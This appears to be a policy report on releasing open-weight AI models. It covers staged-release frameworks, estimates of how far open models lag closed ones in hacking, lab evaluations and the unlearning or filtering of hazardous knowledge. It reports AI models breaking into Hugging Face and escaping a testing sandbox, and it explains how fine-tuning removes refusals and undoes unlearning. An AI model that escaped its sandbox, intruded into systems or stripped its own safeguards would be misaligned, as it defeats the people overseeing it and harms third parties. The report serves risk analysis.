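A large enough danger could outweigh all these benefits. Brooks would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Those measures might include fixing vulnerable software or controlling the materials for dangerous weapons. Under this rule, speculative projections of harm would not justify restricting open models, just as they would not justify restricting electricity or the web.

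In August 2025, Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to maintain for hacking after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face eleven months later. His rule can account for the new evidence, but the most convincing evidence that an open model is harmful may come from attacks that use its published weights, when it is too late to recall them.

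Brooks partly deals with this by accepting mandatory outside evaluations before release, if necessary. Developers would share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and document their reasons for publishing. This is close to the testing Amodei wants, but Brooks would still let a developer publish a model whose results were worrying and inconclusive.

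## The case for releasing in stages and only with evidence of safety

When a model's test results are worrying but inconclusive, people who favour staged release would withhold the weights for now, let a limited group use the model, and decide again when they know more. Brooks would publish the weights at once in such cases.

Thinking Machines states this view clearly in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Özcan and colleagues had argued for something similar a year earlier, and accept that some models may never be safe to open. The most detailed version is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia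 AI wrote with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. Together, these proposals give developers a procedure to follow before each release.

### Comparing the model with what already exists

The developer starts by measuring how far the model is from the best closed and open models. Tse and colleagues would base the level of scrutiny on the distance from the closed frontier. A model above that frontier would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model at parity would need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below the frontier would need only simplified checks. They give no figures for these boundaries.

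Thinking Machines compared Inkling mainly with other open models to see what the release would add to the weights people could already download. It also considered whether Inkling's easy customisation, or its ability to handle images and audio, might make existing dangers more accessible.

The marginal risk of a new open release is better measured against existing open models than against closed ones, because the provider of a closed model can cut off an attacker's access. Tse and colleagues include closed models in their baseline, which could make a new open release look safer than it is.

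### Testing without the safeguards

Testing a model as released shows only the minimum capability an attacker could get from it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models through malicious fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights, and to give auditors full access. They would also set a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a closed provider's controls remove some of the risk.

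Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. These versions were still comparable to existing open models on tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk existing open models already pose.

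The fine-tuning study is limited because training a model to comply doesn't necessarily teach it anything new. A well-funded attacker could also train the model on specialist biology or hacking tasks, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

### Naming the attackers

A model may be useless to one attacker but enable another to succeed. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. But ordinary users can download a copy whose safeguards a professional team has already removed, so a developer can't assume that unskilled attackers will use the original version.

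In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) describes attackers more precisely by rating them on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One example is a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone in a shared university laboratory, with less than $1,000 and one to six months. Another is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million who want to finish within a week.

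These attackers call for different tests. The graduate already knows the biology, so Zhang would test whether the model helps trained biologists plan a project. The criminals know little about their target, and a test for them should measure how much the model speeds up their research.

Few companies are this specific about the attacker they have in mind. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some did not describe an attacker. Magic, an AI coding company, described a talented undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing. Two developers can therefore both report a low biological risk after testing for attackers with quite different skills and resources.

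Zhang's own ratings show how easily such descriptions go wrong. The graduate has hardly used AI beyond consumer chat apps but gets a skill rating meant for people who run their own models. The difference matters a lot for an open-weight release, because someone at the lower skill level would need help to use the downloaded weights at all.

### Choosing an access tier

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release until a new evaluation. The choice depends on where people will use the model (E), who might misuse it (T), what it can do (C), and how well society can withstand the harm (R). A model crosses the threshold when

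$$\text{exposure}(E,T,C) > R$$

This is shorthand for a judgement, since they propose no scale for measuring either side. But it does capture an important feature of the staged view, that better defences can make the same model acceptable later.

Developers have several options between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted defenders early access through the company's servers, then allowing fine-tuning there. Vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals, and the public could use a monitored version before the weights come out. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, where researchers work with a model without receiving its weights, and downloads for verified researchers, similar to the UK Biobank's controls on medical data.

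Verified downloads are much riskier than the other options because recipients can leak the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Fine-tuning on the provider's servers avoids handing over the weights. Thinking Machines sells this service as Tinker, so the company has a commercial reason to favour this stage.

The hardest part is deciding what would justify the next tier. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence would be enough, what should pause the process, or how to measure society's readiness. Tse and colleagues want new tests after any material change, such as to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release, but they don't specify what results a model would need to pass.

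### A model strong in coding and weaker in biology

Suppose a developer's new model matches the closed frontier in coding but is six months behind it in biology. Suppose also that the best open model is four months behind the frontier in coding and equal to the new model in biology.

Under Tse and colleagues' framework, parity in coding requires standardised evaluation, and tests on a copy without safeguards. If that copy could seriously help hackers but precautions made the risk tolerable, the model would be in the yellow zone. Biology looks safer because of the six-month lag, but the lag alone settles nothing. If closed models crossed the biological red line nine months ago, the new model is already three months past it. The developer can't publish the coding half of the weights and keep the biology half, so the stricter result applies to the whole model:

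$$\text{access allowed} = \min(\text{access for coding},\ \text{access for biology})$$

Thinking Machines' comparison with open models leads to a different conclusion. In biology, the release adds little because an equally capable model is already available. In coding, it puts attackers four months ahead of the best open alternative, so the company would probably give defenders access first and hold back the weights. A model could therefore pass Thinking Machines' comparison in biology even after crossing Tse and colleagues' red line, because the red line is an absolute limit that doesn't depend on which models are already available.

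Özcan and colleagues would want a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model meets a defined standard. If the model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, verified researchers might still receive it.

Zhang proposes that the developer describe the attackers before running any tests. The five criminals can build software around a model but can't alter its weights, so a realistic test would give them a copy whose safeguards someone else had already removed. The graduate couldn't afford to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro and would probably need a hosting company, which might notice the requests. Zhang's method doesn't determine whether the model should be released, because it leaves acceptable risk and staged-release policy to others.

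### Using the delay to prepare

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should use this gap to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. In symbols:

$$\text{buffer} = t_{\text{widely available}} - t_{\text{clearly foreseen}}$$

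A targeted delay lengthens the buffer by pushing back the first date, and better forecasting lengthens it by bringing the second date forward. One way to improve forecasting is to run trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks.

Toner doesn't think restrictions can work indefinitely. Although the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep that ability from terrorists would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Nuclear controls had an advantage because weapons depend on enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues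 (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm from whatever spreads.

Z.ai briefly delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks, test its safeguards and give selected security partners access. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai released the weights on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement.

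Three weeks is probably enough time to start fixing the flaws, but not to finish. The ledger lists about nine flaws per project, and users still have to install each patch after the maintainers write it. Developers can restrict closed models for longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary measures with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest hacking models.

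Biology needs a much longer buffer. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broad-spectrum antivirals, though she stresses that she is not an expert in the field. Screening rules might take months, but new drugs usually take years. If open models trail closed ones by only two to five months, as Hugging Face estimates, most of this work has to begin long before a closed model shows the dangerous ability. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She concedes that very fast progress could leave too little time, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already released more dangerous.

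### Who judges the evidence

Thinking Machines and Z.ai both decided for themselves when their safety evidence was good enough for release. Outside testers help, but a developer that picks the testers and interprets their results is still assessing its own model. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the documentation for Thinking Machines' model much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. The company published a fuller account of its safety tests two weeks later, after the weights were public. Z.ai co-wrote the framework that presents its own GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access.

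Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods. They acknowledge that the institutes have different mandates, with Britain's focused on frontier safety and Singapore's more on particular applications. Zhang proposes an independent auditor and a public registry, where developers would record their assumptions about attackers before seeing the test results. This would make it harder to choose assumptions afterwards that make a model look safe. But the auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it described, and a company with a dangerous model could pass that check.

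A deeper problem is that tests may be unable to supply the evidence this view demands. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If developers had to prove safety, they might never publish another strong model. Thinking Machines used a weaker standard when it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That standard is workable for a model behind the frontier, because experience with similar open models provides some reassurance. There is no such experience at the frontier, so the decision to release depends much more on how people treat uncertainty.

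### When a rival publishes first

A cautious developer can lose customers without making anyone safer. If it holds a model back for six months and a competitor publishes an equally capable one after two, attackers get those capabilities four months before the cautious developer planned to release them. The competitor's release also becomes part of the baseline for marginal risk, so a test based only on marginal risk lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

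Özcan and colleagues saw an early version of this in 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a possible biological and chemical weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But the example does show that one company's caution does little to restrain another company.

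A short delay costs less if the developer can sell access in the meantime. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to vetted partners first and then more widely through its servers before it published the weights. Selling access this way probably makes a wait of a few weeks affordable, but a wait of a year would be much harder to sustain without an agreement among competitors or a law that binds them.

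### Whether the weights ever come out

Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically end in published weights, but the delays so far have been short. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company released Inkling's weights immediately and held back Inkling-Small's until it finished testing. Both were available by the end of July. The delay for GLM-5.3 lasted three weeks. These cases are little evidence of what would happen with a model above a danger threshold, since Thinking Machines found no material added risk and Z.ai didn't publish its framework, which includes a red zone, until November.

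Such a model could still become safe enough to publish if defences improved or the developer found a lasting way to remove the dangerous ability. That might take months of patching for hacking, but it could take years for biological weapons, and by then the model would no longer be near the frontier. Staged release could end the open release of the most dangerous models while they are still at the frontier, without any formal ban and even if every developer eventually published its weights.

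## How soon open models reach dangerous capabilities

A developer that holds back a dangerous model buys time only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. A rough estimate of that date needs two numbers:

$$\text{arrival date} = \text{date a closed model crossed the threshold} + \text{lag}$$

By this calculation, open models match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The first period is over, and the estimate probably held for writing attack code, though only just. The calculation is much less useful for biological weapons, because these lag measurements don't cover biology.

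### What a lag measures

The usual method, which yaroslavvb sets out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), takes an open model released on date D and finds T, the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high:

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago a closed model reached 51, and open models may take a good deal longer than that to reach 60.

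*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of open models behind the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026. At OpenAI's pace, open models would therefore need about eight months to gain those 8 points, twice the measured four-month lag.

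Other estimates of the general lag are somewhat longer. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to eight months based on other organisations' data. Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

### The lag in hacking

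A general score is a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI compared open and closed models on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, and the hardest usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

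The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI's overall estimate of a four to seven month lag therefore describes the better of the two open models. The better model is the right one for estimating when open models become dangerous, because attackers need only one capable model.

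AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't optimize its setup for them. But it cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

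A later measurement gives some support to that caution. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind the frontier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). The lag may be longer because closed models pulled away after April, or because of the choice of tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch's figures suggest the opposite for open models in general.

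| Source | Date | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
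| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, whole network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

An attacker with a weaker open model can also afford many more attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

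### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 was the next open model to move ahead. AISI and CAISI tested it together shortly before Moonshot published the weights in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder.

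K3 was weakest at the most dangerous part of the test, arbitrary code execution, which means running any program the attacker likes on the target machine. It never achieved this, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 could write part of an exploit, but a real attacker would still have had to finish it.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

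With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). On a real network, though, each failed attempt could alert the defenders, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 made clear progress on a suite of long attacks in which GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but it had no verified successes on a harder suite called FrontierCyber. Neither assessment suggests that K3 had caught up with the best closed models.

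Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. Moonshot announced it on 24 October, 100 days after unveiling K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the score on Moonshot's in-house hacking test rose from 33 to 81, even though the company had filtered the training data. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was only three percentage points ahead on another important benchmark. Artificial Analysis, which is independent of Moonshot, also gave K3.1 Pro the highest hacking score of any open-weight model and noted that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds.

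### The thresholds closed models have crossed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models at attacks with many steps. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to restrict to selected partners, which makes it a useful reference point, though not a formal threshold.

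On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework.

An AISI test published in December gives a better idea of what a model at this level can do. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with much stronger protection than The Last Ones and no route deliberately left open. The models had to take control of the research department's Windows computers without any hints. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time.

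The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If an open model reached this level at a similar price, the cost would deter very few criminals.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff watched the network, and one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

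Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. In June 2026 the company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. At least on Anthropic's reading, no closed model has crossed CB-2, so the arrival formula gives no date for it.

### The arrival dates, and a check on the first

With AISI's lag of four to seven months, the calculation for hacking is:

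$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Mythos Preview: } & \text{7 April 2026} + 4 \text{ to } 7 \text{ months} = \text{7 August to 7 November 2026} \\
\text{GPT-6 Astra: } & \text{1 September 2026} + 4 \text{ to } 7 \text{ months} = \text{1 January to 1 April 2027}
\end{aligned}$$

Epoch's lag of six to seven months would narrow the first range to October and early November, and the second to March 2027.

GLM-5.3 is the first candidate for an open model at Mythos Preview's level. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic put it in that class. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and Epoch's measurement suggests otherwise. A model six to seven months behind in late summer would match the closed frontier of January to early March, before Mythos Preview existed.

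Even so, GLM-5.3 could already do real damage. When a software maker fixes a security flaw, the change to the code often reveals where the flaw was. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use a short delay to patch software, because the patches can help attackers until users install them.

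Kimi K3.1 Pro is the stronger candidate. It is just behind Mythos 5, which is probably at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so it has probably reached roughly Preview's level. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, two days before the end of the predicted range, so the prediction was about right. An estimate of four months for the lag would have been far too short.

This conclusion is more certain for exploit writing than for attacks on whole networks. A model can write excellent attack code but lose track of a 32-step plan, and K3.1 Pro's hacking benchmark scores don't show whether it would. Running K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones and Zero Energy under the conditions AISI used for the closed models would be a good test.

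### Why Astra's level could come earlier or later

The same calculation may work less well for Astra, because the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. After such a jump, open models may take longer to catch up than a lag measured during steadier progress suggests. AISI gave the same warning about the jumps in April.

Open models' skills are also uneven. K3 was close to the frontier in some kinds of work, but The Decoder notes that it was far behind in exploits and suggests distillation as a possible cause. Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs, so it may teach little about tasks the other model refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted customers, so rivals may have little to copy. Limits on China's supply of advanced chips could add further delay.

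A developer that builds such a model may not publish it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model closed, and that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release. A Chinese company could therefore match Astra on schedule without releasing an equally dangerous model for download.

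There are also reasons to expect an earlier date. The formula counts from a public announcement, but closed developers have stronger models than the public can see, such as the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack. If a company keeps a model secret for longer than usual, open developers have more time to catch up before the announcement, and the remaining wait could be shorter than the usual lag. Moonshot also improved very quickly between July and October, so one strong update could shorten the lag by months.

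Users can also get more out of an open model after its release. The Israeli company A Security put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 into a system of four cooperating agents and asked them to exploit flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Both matched or beat all five closed models in the test. V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison included no Anthropic model, and breaking into a small web application is far easier than Zero Energy. But the test shows that a cheap open model in a good system can outperform a more expensive closed one on some attacks.

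An open model at Astra's level looks more likely in March or April 2027 than in January. Open models reached Mythos Preview's level at the late end of its range, and Chinese developers have since become more cautious about hacking abilities. A date after April would not be surprising.

### Evidence that attackers use open models

Criminals became interested in open models well before K3.1 Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw users of Russian-language forums discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Another security executive told Axios that the model could help intruders find creative ways to move through a network. Both work for companies that sell security services, and forum discussions are only weak evidence of attacks.

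There is better evidence for DeepSeek. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers use open models in practice, but not how much the model helped them. The marginal risk depends on whether the same hackers would have attacked fewer organisations, or failed more often, with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

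A rise in security problems does not show that open models caused it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and sees it as the point when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise. But researchers who find and report flaws also use AI, so some of the disclosures may be their work, and some of the AI involved was probably closed.

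An incident with Kimi K3 raises concerns about control more than crime. In August, the American company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped a test environment that AISI had developed and reached information outside it, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes similar incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Ding and Anderson add that K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, so this was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But Moonshot, unlike OpenAI, can't shut down every copy of its model.

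### Biology in the laboratory

Biological misuse is harder to study because a wrong answer may look convincing until someone tries it. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But these are written tests, and someone with no laboratory experience may still be unable to follow a good protocol.

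The research organisation Active Site tested this directly in a randomised trial published in 2026. It gave 153 novices tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference, about four people versus five, is too small to be meaningful.

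The results for single tasks were slightly more worrying. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models, but they could have done anything from modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

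The volunteer study is now out of date for open models as well as closed ones. Open models generally lag closed ones by three to eight months, so they would have caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 by the spring of 2026 at the latest. The strongest open models of December 2026 are probably more helpful than any model the volunteers used, and their safeguards are often weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, even before anyone tried to remove its refusals.

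Anthropic has also tested open models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development, and found that they usually fell between its mid-range Sonnet models and Mythos-class ones. This is a rough placement on a scale chosen by a competitor, and it doesn't show whether a novice could make a pathogen. Another trial like Active Site's, using a current open model with its refusals removed, would be much better evidence. But it would need far more participants, or easier core tasks, to detect a moderate effect when only about one person in twenty completes the sequence.

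## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a model or removed

If a developer could take the dangerous knowledge out of a model and leave the rest, it could publish the weights with much less risk. Training the model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because users can remove the refusals and the knowledge is still there. The two main alternatives are unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge or skills, and data filtering, which removes the relevant text before training so that the model never learns it.

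For biology, filtering looks much more durable than unlearning, though the longest reported attack against it would cost only about $100 in computing. The prospects are worse for hacking, where Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro removed only a small part of the model's hacking ability.

### Unlearning with RMU

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, makes these activations meaningless when the text is about a dangerous subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions to test it. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a biological, chemical or cyber attack, but leave out the most sensitive details.

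To apply RMU, a developer collects a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text. It keeps an unchanged copy of the model and picks a random direction in the space of possible activations, which stays fixed from then on. It then fine-tunes the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \left\| M_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \left\| M_{\text{new}}(x) - M_{\text{old}}(x) \right\|^2$$

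M_new(x) stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and M_old(x) for those in the unchanged copy. The random direction is u, and c sets how far along it the activations should go, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. 𝔼 means an average over the texts in a set, and α is the weight the developer gives to preserving everything else.

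The forget term is small only if every hazardous text produces nearly the same activations. The later layers then receive almost the same input for a question about growing a virus as for one about spreading it, so the model can't give a useful answer to either. The retain term is small if ordinary text produces the same activations as before, which keeps the model useful for everything else.

Li and colleagues also published scores for CUT, a method similar to RMU. CUT uses the difference between the model's activations when the prompt describes it as a novice in a subject and when the prompt describes it as an expert, whereas RMU uses a random direction. The developer only has to change three layers.

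| Model | Biology questions | Hacking questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests, so both models ended up close to guessing on the dangerous subjects. They lost little general knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar pattern for RMU in biology. But losses in neighbouring subjects were larger than the averages suggest. Zephyr also lost introductory virology and computer security, which medical students and network administrators need.

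### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge with an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer. The search got the original model to answer in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They tried only one biology question and one hacking question, and the attack did not involve changing the model's weights, which someone who has downloaded a model can do.

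The method suits closed models better. Li and colleagues presented it mainly as a tool for closed providers, who can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. The developer of an open model can apply it only before releasing the weights.

Fine-tuning attacks have generally undone unlearning quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many experiments in which attackers overcame existing safeguards within several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. To explain this, it quotes Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. RMU seems to fit this description. It leaves most of the network unchanged, so an attacker probably only has to undo the diversion in a few layers rather than teach the model biology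 again.

The knowledge can even come back by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that also scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective. A hospital could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning a model protected this way on its own records.

### Filtering the training data

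O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI or at AISI, tested whether a model that never learned dangerous knowledge would be harder to attack. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others only on text that had passed a filter.

The filter started with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, checked the rest and rejected those it rated as probably hazardous. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.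 The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers tested what the models knew with the biology questions from Li and colleagues. A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did better than chance on ordinary multiple choice, and circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more than filtering did.

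The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the test of harmless biology covered only high-school and college material. The researchers left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A virologist would probably find the filtered models much less useful than the unfiltered one, but the results don't measure that difference.

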